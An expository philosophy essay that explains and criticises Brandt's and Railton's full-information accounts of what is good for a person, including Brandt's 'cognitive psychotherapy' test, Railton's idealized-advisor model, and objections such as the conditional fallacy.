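# Railton's and Brandt's full-information accounts of a person's good

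## Why a person's wants need correcting before they can define the person's good

A full-information account defines what is good for a person by what that person would want if fully informed. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, both philosophers at the University of Michigan, developed influential versions. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt asks which of a person's desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton asks what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. Both accounts start from the desires people already have and then correct them.

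A person's good here means their non-moral good, which is what is good for them as distinct from what is morally right. Friends argue about it when they ask whether a job in another city would suit somebody. Railton (2003), in *Facts and values*, describes it as the value at stake when people disagree about which lives are good to lead or what is desirable as an end in itself, and he sets aside moral and aesthetic value. Other philosophers call it welfare, well-being or prudential value. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains prudential value as what we seek for ourselves when we look after our own interests, and for others when we try to benefit them.

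What is good for a person can differ from what is morally right. Somebody who donates a kidney to a stranger may do something admirable and end up worse off. Railton also allows for the opposite case, in which some people could need unappetizing or even repulsive things to flourish. He would rather condemn a cruel desire as morally bad than insist that satisfying it could never be good for anyone. A value also doesn't become a moral one because a person puts it above everything else. If it did, Railton points out, pets and mementos would have moral value.

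An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. A traveler may want a train ticket only as a means of reaching the coast, but want to see the sea for no further reason. Learning that the train does not go to the coast would correct the desire for the ticket, but it is much less clear whether facts can correct the wish to see the sea. David Hume thought that a passion is contrary to reason only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not achieve its end. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) follow Hume's remark with a list of desires that people nonetheless criticize, including childish, whimsical and self-destructive ones. Brandt and Railton both allow information to correct intrinsic desires, so their theories offer more than advice about means.

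Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two cases against the simplest desire-based account of a person's good, which counts whatever she wants as good for her. In the first, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage would be doomed and unsatisfying, so getting what she wants would leave her no better off. In the second, a person has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. Eating some would benefit him, even though none of his present wants would lead him to it.

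Removing every want that rests on a mistake would solve the marriage case but not the pineapple case, where there is no mistaken want to remove. A theory that handles both must allow information to create wants as well as remove them, so it must give weight to wants the person does not yet have.

One might then ask why the theory should keep desires at all. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, the philosopher Don Loeb sees two intuitions behind theories of this kind. The first, which is internalist, is that how things go for a person depends substantially on what that person desires, so a person's good must have some connection with what can move that person. It would be odd to count health or knowledge as *his* good if it didn't move him at all, however well he understood it. The second, which is epistemic, is that informed motives are a better guide than uninformed ones. Loeb objects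 that no full-information account can satisfy both. If the informed person stays close to the actual one, he can take in only so many facts and will miss some that matter. If he takes in everything, his desires may no longer be recognizably those of the person whose good is in question.

### From Mill's judges to full information

The idea is older than Brandt. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are better in quality than others, and he left the ranking to "competent judges", people who know both of the pleasures in question. Sobel traces the later theories to this view. On his reading, if a person fully acquainted with two options intrinsically prefers the first, moral considerations aside, then the first does more for that person's well-being, whatever else is true of either. This goes somewhat beyond what Mill wrote. Sumner (1992) documents in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*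 that Mill thought happiness consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, and Mill's judges rank only pleasures, not everything a person might want.

Still, pleasure and preference accounts of a person's good are close, and Sumner shows where the utilitarians moved partway from the first to the second. Jeremy Bentham treated pleasures as sensations with a common feeling tone. James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, also offered a different account, on which pleasant sensations are simply the ones we like and wish to prolong. Henry Sidgwick looked for a quality shared by bodily and refined intellectual enjoyments and found only that people apprehend them all as desirable. If our attitude toward an experience is what makes it a pleasure, it is natural to ask why that attitude should count only when its object is an experience.

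Sidgwick also supplied the classic formula. If we explain "good" through desire, he wrote in *The Methods of Ethics*, we must look to what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of actually having the thing. The emotional requirement is hard to meet, since a medical student may know exactly how long a hospital shift lasts but have no idea how the third one in a row feels. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied much the same idea to a whole plan of life, the one a person would choose after careful deliberation in light of the relevant facts.

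Sobel's version of Mill's test includes the qualification "moral considerations aside", which matters more than it seems to. The kidney donor may know everything and still want to give the kidney. If every informed desire counted toward her good, informed self-sacrifice would be impossible, so most of these theorists count only some informed desires. Sobel admits that it has proved difficult to say which ones.

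### Naturalism and reforming definitions

Railton is a naturalist about value. He thinks that facts about what is good for someone consist in natural facts about people's psychology, constitution and circumstances, and that we discover them much as we discover other facts about the world. He defines a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want them to want. The everyday word "good" clearly does not mean this, and he does not claim that it does. He is offering a reforming definition, which is a proposal to replace an unclear word with a clearer one that serves the same purpose. Zoologists changed the meaning of "fish" in a similar way when they stopped counting whales as fish.

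A reforming definition changes what a critic has to show. Someone can always grant that their informed self would want something for them and still ask whether it is *good* for them. Railton accepts that this question stays open, because nobody can prove or disprove a definition, but definitions can still be better or worse. His should be clear and noncircular. People should still be able to use the word "good" to guide and criticize choices, and there should be a plausible link between what is good for people and what would move them once they had scrutinized their wants. The defined notion must also contribute to empirical theories that are supported by evidence and explain how people actually fare. If those theories fail, he expects the definition to fail too, and he likes naturalism partly because it offers "such ample opportunities to be shown wrong".

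### Whether to correct wants at all

Subjectivists about well-being hold that the right sort of desire *makes* a thing good for a person and is not just evidence that it is good. In *Why idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles them to correct anyone's wants, and he uses the example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because there is a correct time and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. But if the watch's reading determined what time it was, a flat battery would not be a defect, since whatever the hands showed would be correct. On this argument, improving an instrument makes sense only if it tracks a truth independent of it, and subjectivists deny that a person's good is independent of their desires.

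As Sobel sets out the argument, the subjectivist faces a bad choice. Actual desires have a natural claim to authority on a subjectivist view, but relying on them leads to hopeless verdicts about a person's good. Correcting the desires improves the verdicts, but the only good reason to correct them seems to be that the verdicts were already true or false. Enoch argues that fitting our judgments is not enough to justify the corrected version, since any number of theories could do that. The philosopher David Lewis had pointed instead to how people deliberate. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it fully and trust the desire that results. Enoch answers that they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, in facts about value that imagining something clearly helps them detect.

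Sobel's own reply accepts that the correcting aims at facts that were there beforehand, but these are non-evaluative facts about what an option would be like. For example, a careful tester who wants to find out which ice cream somebody likes best might have him cleanse his palate between flavors, make sure he is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavor. The test can also be double-blind. Nobody needs an opinion about which flavor ought to win in order to run this test or to see why he should cleanse his palate.

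Behind the ice cream example is Sobel's claim that an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart pictures a marriage quite unlike the one she would get. She wants to marry him in an ordinary sense, but her desire is not a response to what the marriage would really be like. People have this in mind when they say afterwards that they never "really" wanted something. Sobel concludes that a theory based on desire has good reason to use informed desires. He also rejects the suspicion that requiring full information is a way of rigging the answers. Critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, and someone trying to fix the answers in advance would be unlikely to choose such an unpredictable procedure.

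This seems right about flavors, but it is unclear how far the point extends, because the taster presumably wanted a flavor he would enjoy all along, and the test merely told him which one that was. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, builds a theory on this idea. He keeps a person's actual intrinsic desires as they are and lets information correct only the choice of means. If someone gets what she thought she wanted and finds it disappointing, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it. His account fits the pineapple example if the man already wants pleasant tastes, and the marriage example if the woman wanted a happy life for its own sake. So neither of Sobel's examples, taken alone, shows that information should reshape intrinsic desires, as Brandt and Railton hold. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*,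 cites a more recent philosopher, Lin, for the view that a theory of welfare needs no idealizing at all.

Sobel does not have to settle the matter with Hubin to answer Enoch, since Enoch also asks Hubin to justify counting intrinsic desires and not others. Enoch thinks a subjectivist should by default count *all* actual desires, because only they connect a person's good with the person as she actually is. Sobel's position is much stronger here. People ask locals which restaurants are good, and nobody feels alienated from themselves by the resulting desire to visit a particular noodle shop. People are also often estranged from desires they do have. If a smoker hates his craving, a theory that gave it full weight would not connect his good more closely with who he is.

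Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel says his defense of idealizing holds only to the extent that the idealized person gets an accurate forecast of the options. He had argued in 1994 that, for some options, it is hard to see how anyone could get one.

The dispute matters less for Brandt and Railton than one would expect, because Enoch concedes that his objection does not apply to revisionary theories, and Sobel counts both men's accounts as revisionary, along with those of Lewis and Bernard Williams. The concession makes sense. Enoch's answer to Lewis was that our ordinary habits of deliberation presuppose independent facts about value. A reformer can reply that this presupposition is mistaken, and still keep the habit of checking one's wants against the facts because the habit is worth keeping. Enoch grants that such a theory has a reason for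 idealizing that is not ad hoc, but he does not think this frees it from other objections.

But people can reject a proposed definition. Suppose a monk learns, on excellent evidence, that a year of city life would give him only accurate and vivid information about how other people live, and that afterward he would have no wish to return to the monastery. He can fully accept this forecast and still ask why what he would want after that year should have any authority over him now. No further fact about the city or himself obviously answers that question. If there is no independent truth about value to support the wants of his informed self, those wants have authority over him only to the extent that he grants it.

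Railton comes close to admitting this. He expects that a person who became vividly convinced that full reflection would not support one of his desires would feel that this counted against acting on it. He adds that neither reason nor logic may require this adjustment, that it might be "merely psychological", and that such psychological facts are exactly what a naturalistic theory of value treats as basic. Railton's expectation is a prediction about people. It is probably right about the woman and her sweetheart, but the monk might well be an exception.

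## Brandt's test: which desires survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts

Seven years before Railton's paper, Brandt proposed a test based on predictions about how people react to facts. On page 113 of *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, he calls a person's desire rational if it would survive "careful cognitive psychotherapy" or be produced by it. A desire is irrational if the person could not keep it while clearly and repeatedly judging what the established facts are. He then offers "rationally desired" as a reforming definition of "good".

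By "cognitive psychotherapy", Brandt means "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, which doesn't require a therapist. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, points out that the name is misleading because Brandt doesn't mean any actual school of therapy. Brandt took the idea from research on treatments that got patients to think about facts and seemed to change what they did. He also held that people always act on desires and never on beliefs alone. So if thinking about facts changes what a patient does, it must have changed what the patient wants.

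### Running the test

A person first isolates an intrinsic desire by putting the thing's probable consequences out of her mind and seeing whether she still wants it. Somebody who wants to play the piano may find that the desire disappears once she stops picturing an audience, in which case she wanted the applause. Brandt applies the same test to aversions. He concentrates on intrinsic desires and aversions, Sennett suggests, because they should be the most resistant to change.

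Next she collects the available and relevant information. Available information is roughly what the science of her day accepts, plus whatever else publicly accessible evidence supports. If a sailor in 1600 loved ship's biscuit, his desire was not irrational just because chemists discovered vitamins three centuries later. Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, a Kantian critique of Humean theories, notes that Brandt also has a less demanding standard, subjective rationality. Someone is objectively rational if she uses all the relevant information available, and subjectively rational if she uses the beliefs that her own evidence supports at the time.

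For Brandt, information is relevant to a desire if it would causally affect that desire. Piper objects that this is circular. She imagines someone who wants alcoholic oblivion and has read in a medical journal what drink does to the liver. If the article doesn't change the desire, the facts about the liver are irrelevant to whether the desire is rational, and no friend can accuse the drinker of ignoring relevant information. The circularity matters less than she suggests, because Brandt could drop the word "relevant", count a desire as rational if no available information would dislodge it, and get the same verdicts. But she is right that he has given up an ordinary way of criticizing people. He gives it up because he wants a test that doesn't require anyone to decide which facts *ought* to move the drinker.

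The person must then bring the facts to mind again and again, in vivid detail, and at the right moment. A gambler, for example, would have to picture his losses repeatedly while he is tempted to gamble, rather than think about them once when he isn't.

Brandt bars some methods that might work better. The person must not rely on anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, or artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Each of these could allow somebody's values to influence the result. If the gambler admires his therapist, he may lose interest in gambling because she disapproves of it, and if she calls it squalid, the word may affect him more than any fact about gambling. If he stayed away because he was paid to, that would show only that he wanted the money.

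Finally, the person sees whether the desire is as strong as before, has weakened, or has vanished. A new desire may also have appeared, which Brandt counts as rational too because the process produced it.

### How people learn and unlearn desires

Brandt thinks that reflecting on facts can change even what a person wants for its own sake, because people acquire many of their desires by conditioning and can lose them in a similar way. In classical conditioning, as Piper describes Brandt's theory, a neutral experience repeatedly accompanies an innately pleasant or unpleasant one, until people respond to the neutral experience as they do to the other. In direct conditioning, the thought of something pleasant repeatedly accompanies something unpleasant, and the person begins to recoil from the pleasant thing. Likings also spread to similar things, and the new liking is stronger when the similarity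 is closer.

A person can unlearn a desire by associating its object with something unpleasant, or by having the object so often without its old accompaniment that the attraction dies out, which psychologists call extinction. The most important process for Brandt is discrimination, in which people remind themselves how one thing differs from another that it resembles. Piper imagines an adult who craves condensed milk, to the exclusion of friendship, because as an infant he associated it with being cared for. Another adult can't relax because her parents punished her for playing. In both cases the cure would be to notice repeatedly that two things that once went together no longer do.

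Brandt describes four ways in which a desire can be mistaken. First, it may depend on a false belief. In Piper's example, someone wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks his parents long for his financial security, then discovers that they care more about his happiness. (He seems to want the job as a means. The example would test Brandt's theory better if he had come to want it for its own sake and forgotten why he first wanted it.) Second, advertising or cultural bias may have created the desire without any experience of its object, as when people look down on a low-prestige job they might enjoy. Third, someone may generalize from an untypical case, so that after one bite she expects every dog to bite. Fourth, severe deprivation in childhood may leave a person with an exaggerated drive for money, power or recognition.

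Piper doubts that reflection would remove desires like these. A rich man who thinks about his poor childhood may congratulate himself on how far he has come and want money more than ever. This seems plausible of some people and not of others, so under Brandt's test the same drive can be irrational in one person and rational in another with a nearly identical history. Sennett considers this a serious defect because the result depends only on how a person *does* respond to the facts, not on how they *should*. But Brandt is defining what is good for a particular person, and it would be surprising if the answer never depended on that person's psychology.

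### The Harvard professor

One of Brandt's cases concerns a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles. The details that follow are our own illustration. The professor hates the idea of living in Los Angeles, even when he puts aside what the move would do to his salary and career. When he asks himself where the feeling came from, he remembers years of jokes by colleagues in Cambridge and one miserable weekend near the airport. So he finds out what the neighborhoods, the department and the traffic are like. Each time the offer comes to mind, he pictures an ordinary working Tuesday there in as much detail as he can. He doesn't ask a colleague he admires whether the move would be a comedown.

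Over four sessions he scores this aversion from 0 to 10, along with two of his other attitudes.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to living in Los Angeles | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Liking for Christmas carols | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Compulsive craving for food | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The aversion halves each time, and by the fourth session seven-eighths of it has gone. Brandt counts a desire as irrational to the *extent* that repeated reflection would diminish it, so the aversion counts as irrational even though at this rate it would never quite reach zero. The professor's liking for carols and his craving for food do not weaken at all, so both are rational. It makes no difference that the craving is stronger, or that he may hate having it.

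None of this settles whether he should accept. He may also want to live near his daughter, and that desire may survive any number of sessions.

### Cravings that facts do not reach

Brandt recognizes that some desires pass his test because people learned them so firmly at an early age that the desires resist extinction. He writes that "by my definition these qualify as rational." He calls this result surprising but does not change the definition.

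Sennett objects that self-destructive desires can pass Brandt's test. He describes a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger to his health, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after his family has left him and he has lost his job and friends. Both desires pass, as would all the desires of a severely psychotic person whom repeated, vivid exposure to the facts could not affect. Sennett argues that, without independent evidence, it is speculation to reply that such people haven't really taken in the facts, and that this reply may simply assume that anyone who had would stop.

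Part of the disagreement is about the word "rational". When Brandt calls a desire rational, he means only that it is not irrational, and he says explicitly that a person need not be irrational for lacking it. In this sense, calling the alcoholic's craving rational means that facts alone will not get rid of it, which may well be true.

Brandt can also distinguish the craving from the drinking. Sennett calls these paradigm cases of irrational *behavior*, but what someone should do depends on all of his desires together. In another example of our own, suppose the alcoholic's craving has a strength of 9, his wish to keep his family 7 and his wish to keep his job 5. If strengths add up and he can have either the drink or the other two, his fully informed desires favor sobriety by 12 to 9. This answer works for these strengths, but if the craving rises to 15, the verdict flips, although only the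 strength of his addiction has changed. Even at 9, Brandt must count the drunkenness as somewhat good for him. This seems wrong if the man would gladly take a pill to be rid of the craving. Railton avoids the difficulty by asking what a fully informed version of the drinker would want his actual self to want.

Sennett suggests replacing Brandt's two categories with three. A desire would be irrational if the procedure alters it, rational if the procedure creates or strengthens it, and non-rational if the procedure leaves it alone. The carols and the craving would then both be non-rational. This is a more natural use of the words, but it creates a new problem for Brandt, who wants "rationally desired" to replace "good". If only rational desires count, the professor's lifelong pleasure in carols contributes nothing to his good, but if non-rational desires also count, so does the craving.

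Norman Daniels, whom Sennett quotes, concluded in 1983 that Brandt's procedure was too weak. He proposed using "more powerful techniques on clearly mistaken desires", and suspected that the learning theory behind Brandt's account was only a fragment of an adequate one. The suspicion is fair, but the proposal requires someone to identify the clearly mistaken desires before the treatment begins. A person who can do that already has a standard for judging desires and hardly needs Brandt's.

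### Why Brandt did not make the test stricter

Brandt considers a stricter test, which would call a desire irrational if it could *conceivably* weaken when people remind themselves how its object differs from whatever they first associated it with. He thinks nearly every learned desire would fail this test, including a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness. Every learned desire has some accidental history, and a patient enough thinker could always find a difference to dwell on. Brandt therefore counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it", which he says keeps the test in some touch with reality.

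Piper replies that this is no distinction, because "would actually" still describes a hypothetical situation, and she can conceive of either desire weakening in one. I think her argument fails. One can conceive of a steel ball shattering on a kitchen floor, but it would not shatter if dropped, whereas a wine glass would. What would happen depends on what the ball and the glass are like, whether or not anybody drops them. Similarly, the professor's psychology can make it true that his aversion would fade and his love of carols would not.

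She has a better point about evidence. If running the procedure is the only way to find out which desires survive it, Brandt can't say in advance that benevolent desires are rational, as he needs to later in the book. His reply would have to come from general psychology, and he does promise early on to state the generalizations he relies on and to give evidence for them where he can. He adds that if they need revising, he will at least have shown how to use a better psychology in the same way. This is reasonable, but it leaves many of his verdicts provisional.

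Sennett raises a related doubt about the evidence from therapy. Many of the treatments that Brandt learned from combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, and nobody knows how well the facts would work alone. Desires also respond to drugs and to reward and punishment, so it is unclear why their response to facts should make facts the proper standard for them. Brandt need not claim that only facts change desires, since drugs can change beliefs too and people still judge beliefs by evidence. But people have an independent reason to judge beliefs by evidence, because evidence bears on whether beliefs are true. Brandt has no such reason for judging intrinsic desires by facts, so he can only hope that people will care whether their desires survive exposure to the facts.

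### One fact, several ways to picture it

Probably the most damaging objection comes from J. David Velleman's 1988 paper on Brandt's definition of "good". People can consider a fact only by representing it in some way, in words or pictures or from some point of view, and different representations of the same fact can affect desires differently. For example, the professor would spend an hour a day driving to work in Los Angeles. Over 250 working days, that adds up to more than ten full days and nights in a car every year. Both descriptions are true, and he can imagine either one vividly, but the daily hour may leave him indifferent while the ten days and nights revive his aversion.

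Brandt asks for an "ideally vivid" representation, but that requirement doesn't settle which one the professor should use. He could use both, but he would still have to decide how often to repeat each and which to think about last. He also can't pick the representation that moves him in the right direction, because the test was supposed to determine that direction. If Brandt required a desire to survive *every* accurate way of picturing the facts, some desires would fail because of a single grotesque but accurate image, and affection for one's mother might again be among them.

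Brandt acknowledges a related difficulty in choosing between actions: people fall short of ideal rationality because they can't hold all the features of their options in mind adequately, or even equally, at once. He advises them to try to picture the outcomes and their probabilities as vividly and equally as possible. That would be enough if limited mental capacity were the only problem. But Velleman's problem would remain even for a mind with unlimited capacity, since it too would need some way of representing what it knew. Brandt's test still gives a definite answer when the way a person pictures a fact makes no difference to the desire. That may well be true of the woman who longs to marry her incompatible sweetheart, but it isn't true of the commute.

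The choice of representation is also one place where values could re-enter a procedure that Brandt calls value-free reflection. Piper finds others in his ideal of deliberation, which favors thought over intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny over spontaneity. She doesn't hold this against him, because she thinks people can't have a rational discussion without valuing such things to some degree. That seems a fair defense of his preference for facts and logic, but it is harder to defend his list of permitted methods in the same way. Sennett asks why Brandt allows repetition, vividness and good timing but not relaxation, when none of them adds to what a person knows. Brandt can reply that relaxation might introduce somebody's values, but a vivid picture might do the same if somebody chose which one to show.

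Brandt claims that "rationally desired" can make every identifiable point that "good" makes in its philosophically important uses, and Sennett complains that he supports this large claim with only two examples. The philosopher R. M. Hare had argued that moral words prescribe as well as describe, and Brandt similarly says that people who call an action rational are also recommending it. This works well enough for the professor's fading aversion, since most people would advise him to discount it. But if people learned that no fact could shift an alcoholic's craving and therefore called it rational, few of them would be recommending drink.

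In 2003 David Zimmerman argued that Brandt does not need cognitive psychotherapy, and that this is good news for idealized-preference theories generally, which define value through corrected preferences. A theory that asks only what a person would want when fully informed doesn't depend on how extinction works or whether relaxation helps. But Noah Lemos, another critic whom Sennett quotes, observed that Brandt would not have needed the therapy if he had only wanted to tell people not to ignore the consequences of what they do. Brandt wanted to explain how facts could change an intrinsic desire. Without the therapy, a theory needs another explanation of that change, and it still faces Velleman's question about how the informed person pictures the facts.

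Brandt moves from rational desires to morality by asking which moral code people would support for their own society if they were fully rational. *The science of man and wide reflective equilibrium* (Brandt, 1990) adds that they should expect to live under it for a lifetime. Brandt expects them to choose a utilitarian code, but Piper argues that this choice comes from their benevolence and has little to do with cognitive psychotherapy.

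## Railton's test: what a fully informed self would want you to want

Brandt considers the desires a person would have after taking in the facts. Railton instead imagines a fully informed version of the person advising the actual one. On page 16 of *Facts and Values*, he writes that somebody's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue". The informed self considers his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and makes no errors of thought or of instrumental rationality, which is skill in choosing means to one's ends. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, calls this the advice model.

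### Building the advisor

*Moral Realism* gives the longer version, which begins with the wants of an ordinary person, A. Railton compares wants to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, the taster and the conditions. Likewise, A wants something because of facts about the thing, A and the circumstances. Railton calls such underlying facts a reduction basis. They explain why A wants the thing, but they don't make it good for A, who may be ignorant or confused.

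Railton gives a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and knowledge of every fact about A's body, mind, abilities, history and surroundings, along with the laws that govern them. He also repairs any defect in A's instrumental rationality, which turns A into A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answer is an objectified interest of A.

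The last step is to find the reduction basis of that interest, the facts about A and his circumstances that led A+ to his answer. Those facts give A an objective interest, and something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one. It is intrinsically good for A if it is in his objective interest without reference to his other objective interests.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveler with an upset stomach who craves a tall glass of milk and doesn't realize he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, and that clear liquids would soon help, even with the homesickness. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Given all this, he would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least to act as if he did. The facts about Lonnie and his circumstances that explain this, which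 Railton calls the reduction basis, include his present tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, the effects of further dehydration and the drinks he can get.

Tad, a traveler in the same condition, wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Both men acted on their wants, so Railton explains the difference by saying that Tad's wants better matched his interests. Tad may have been lucky or known the standard treatment. Even if Lonnie had been just as sure about the milk, it would still have made him feel worse.

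A doctor could explain Tad's recovery in terms of water and salts, without mentioning anyone's good. Railton replies that physics underlies chemical valence too, yet chemists still explain a great deal with valence. This comparison shows that interests *could* explain things, but valence belongs to a powerful theory of how substances combine, and Railton says only that a comparable theory of interests may be possible.

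### Why the facts make the claim true

Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Those facts also explain the recommendation. He compares this to radioactive decay. Suppose someone who knew all the relevant physics would give a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physical facts and the laws of quantum mechanics make the chance one in five, and they explain her estimate rather than the other way around.

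The analogy gives Railton an answer to Enoch, who argued that improving a watch makes sense only if the time does not depend on what the watch shows. A+ is a better guide than A to facts that don't depend on either man's opinion. But physicists can explain the chance of decay without mentioning what anyone would think about it. In Railton's account, Lonnie's dehydration, his tastes and the stock of the nearest shop amount to an interest in water only because knowing about them would lead Lonnie-Plus to want it for Lonnie. Sweetness is a closer comparison than uranium, since sugar's chemistry makes it sweet only because of how sugar affects people who taste it.

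In *Ideal Decisions* (2005), the philosopher Richard Chappell also puts the facts first, but he wonders whether A+ is needed. Perhaps A's good is the fulfillment of A's own desires, and A+ only corrects mistakes about how to fulfill them. A commenter named David replied with the case of a slave whose owners forbid him to read. If the slave knew what books contain, he might want knowledge for its own sake, though he doesn't now. Chappell conceded that, if such cases exist, A+'s advice may differ from what would fulfill A's existing desires.

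### How people learn their interests

Lonnie can also learn what is good for him without Lonnie-Plus. In Railton's story, he drinks the milk and feels much worse. Still longing for something familiar, he notices a 7-Up sign in a shop window and drinks two lukewarm bottles. His mood improves within hours, and after drinking several more that night he wakes up feeling much better. When he falls ill on later trips, he looks for 7-Up, or failing that a local lime soda or even the mineral water he used to scorn. Eventually he wants clear liquids whenever he feels like this, though he may never find out that he was dehydrated.

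Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. People tend to keep the wants they can satisfy with good results, and experience gradually changes the others. Brandt uses conditioning to explain how reflecting on facts could remove a desire, whereas Railton uses it to explain how people who hardly reflect can come to want what is good for them. He argues that creatures who rely on wants more than instincts would not have lasted long if their wants had never adjusted to their needs. He also predicts from the mechanism that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, that they will improve with experience, and that they will agree most about basic needs, where they are most alike.

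He admits that the argument has a "breezy plausibility". The mechanism works well for thirst because relief comes within hours. It may also work for a student who takes courses in mathematics and philosophy and finds that philosophy suits him better. But many people live a normal life without ever noticing some of their most fundamental interests. A quick reward can also mislead people about what is good for them, as when a drink relieves an alcoholic tonight but harms him over ten years.

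People also learn by trial and error only what satisfies them, and A+ might recommend something that doesn't, such as learning a painful truth about one's family. Lonnie's progress therefore supports Railton's definition only if what A+ would recommend is mostly the same as what satisfies people. Railton expects that it is, because people care a great deal about well-being and suffering even on reflection. His expectation is plausible in cases like a stomachache but much less certain in cases like the family secret.

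### The conditional fallacy

Suppose a filmgoer wants to see a film tonight but doesn't know when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows, so she has no desire to look up the showtimes. If the filmgoer's good were whatever her informed self wanted for itself, looking up the showtimes would do the filmgoer no good, even though she would probably miss the film without them.

A definition commits the conditional fallacy when it relies on a hypothetical situation whose occurrence would change the thing being defined. Robert Shope named the error in 1978. In *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, he finds Rawls's and Brandt's definitions unsatisfactory mainly because they depend on what would happen if something else were the case. Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us as We Are*, illustrates the fallacy with a definition of ability under which a person can do something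 if, having chosen to do it, she would succeed. A woman attacked on a dark street would have screamed if she had chosen to, but she was too terrified to choose. Under the definition she was able to scream, because supposing that she chose to scream removes the terror that made her unable to.

Asking what her informed self would advise solves the filmgoer's problem. Her informed self doesn't need the showtimes but would want the actual filmgoer to look them up. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses Sobel's case of a food with a taste so unusual that people are glad to have tried it once and never want it again. A+ has tried it and doesn't want any, but can still recommend it to A. Advice can also take account of A's faults. Southwood describes a squash player who can't shake hands with a victorious opponent without punching her in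 the face. A calm and rational version of this player would shake hands, but would advise the actual player to stay away.

Chappell shows in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) that a problem remains. Suppose A's strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent. Railton's idealization need not remove this desire, so A+ may share it. But being in A's place would be a severe decline in intelligence for A+, so he would want to die if he were there. A himself has suffered no such decline, and death is plainly not in his interest.

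Chappell reports a repair by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, which fixes what A's desire refers to before idealizing him. A+ then wants only to be no less intelligent than *A*, and becoming A would satisfy that desire. Chappell prefers to ask A+ what he wants on the supposition that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. Both repairs deal with the example and keep Railton's basic idea, though they change the question Railton puts to A+.

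Railton raises a more general version of the problem in note 15 of *Moral Realism*. He says that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own present desires when he imagines being A. Giving people the knowledge they need to judge their interests may also change the psychology on which those interests depend. Even asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers. Railton concludes that such measurements need a "perturbation theory", an account of how measuring something changes it.

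Railton can say that A's interests existed before anyone measured them, just as a small cup of tea has a temperature before a cold thermometer cools it. Anyone who knows how much heat the thermometer absorbs can work out how hot the tea was. But to make a similar correction, Railton would need to know which changes in A+'s wants reveal A's interests and which are side effects of becoming A+. Chappell imagines that learning everything about snails would, for no intelligible reason, make people want to count blades of grass for its own sake, and he thinks this desire would have no authority over anyone.

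One commenter replied that A+ would know how he had acquired such a strange desire and might want to be rid of it. The advice model helps here, since A+ can want to count grass without wanting A to want it. But if A+ wants as many people as possible to count grass, he will want A to start counting too.

### Whether A could accept the advice

Shemmer asks why A+, the informed self, should give A good advice. A+ might want leisure for himself and hard work for A, and this would show only that he had a perverse wish to see A suffer. Railton can't require A+ to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and a person's good is what Railton is trying to define.

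Shemmer therefore proposes other conditions. The advice must be reasonable, respect A's autonomy, and give definite results. To respect A's autonomy, A+ must be able to justify the advice at least to someone A could reasonably trust.

Shemmer then considers several readings of Railton's formula. The first is that A+ wants A to have a different desire right now. But suppose A is about to drink bitter lemonade that he thinks is gin. A sudden, unexplained aversion to the glass would be a strange break in his mental life, and it would be unreasonable to wish it on him. The second reading is that A+ imagines A already knows everything A+ knows. But then A is no longer different from A+, and the advice is useless to the actual A. The third is that A+ wants A to have the desire once A learns that A+ recommends it. Shemmer thinks this comes closer, but only if it would be rational for A to follow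 the recommendation.

On Shemmer's final reading of Railton, A+ can recommend only what he can connect to A's existing goals, or to goals A ought to have, by evidence that other people could check. A+ can warn A that a glass contains petrol, because A wants to live and a chemist could test the glass. If A has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, A+ can't recommend vanilla, because liking vanilla is not a means to anything A already wants. A+ also can't steer A away from a good Bond film that A is in the mood for, even though A will sit through it wishing he had gone to a drama. Most people would say that A would have been better off at the drama. Shemmer concludes that they must give up either this intuition or Railton's analysis.

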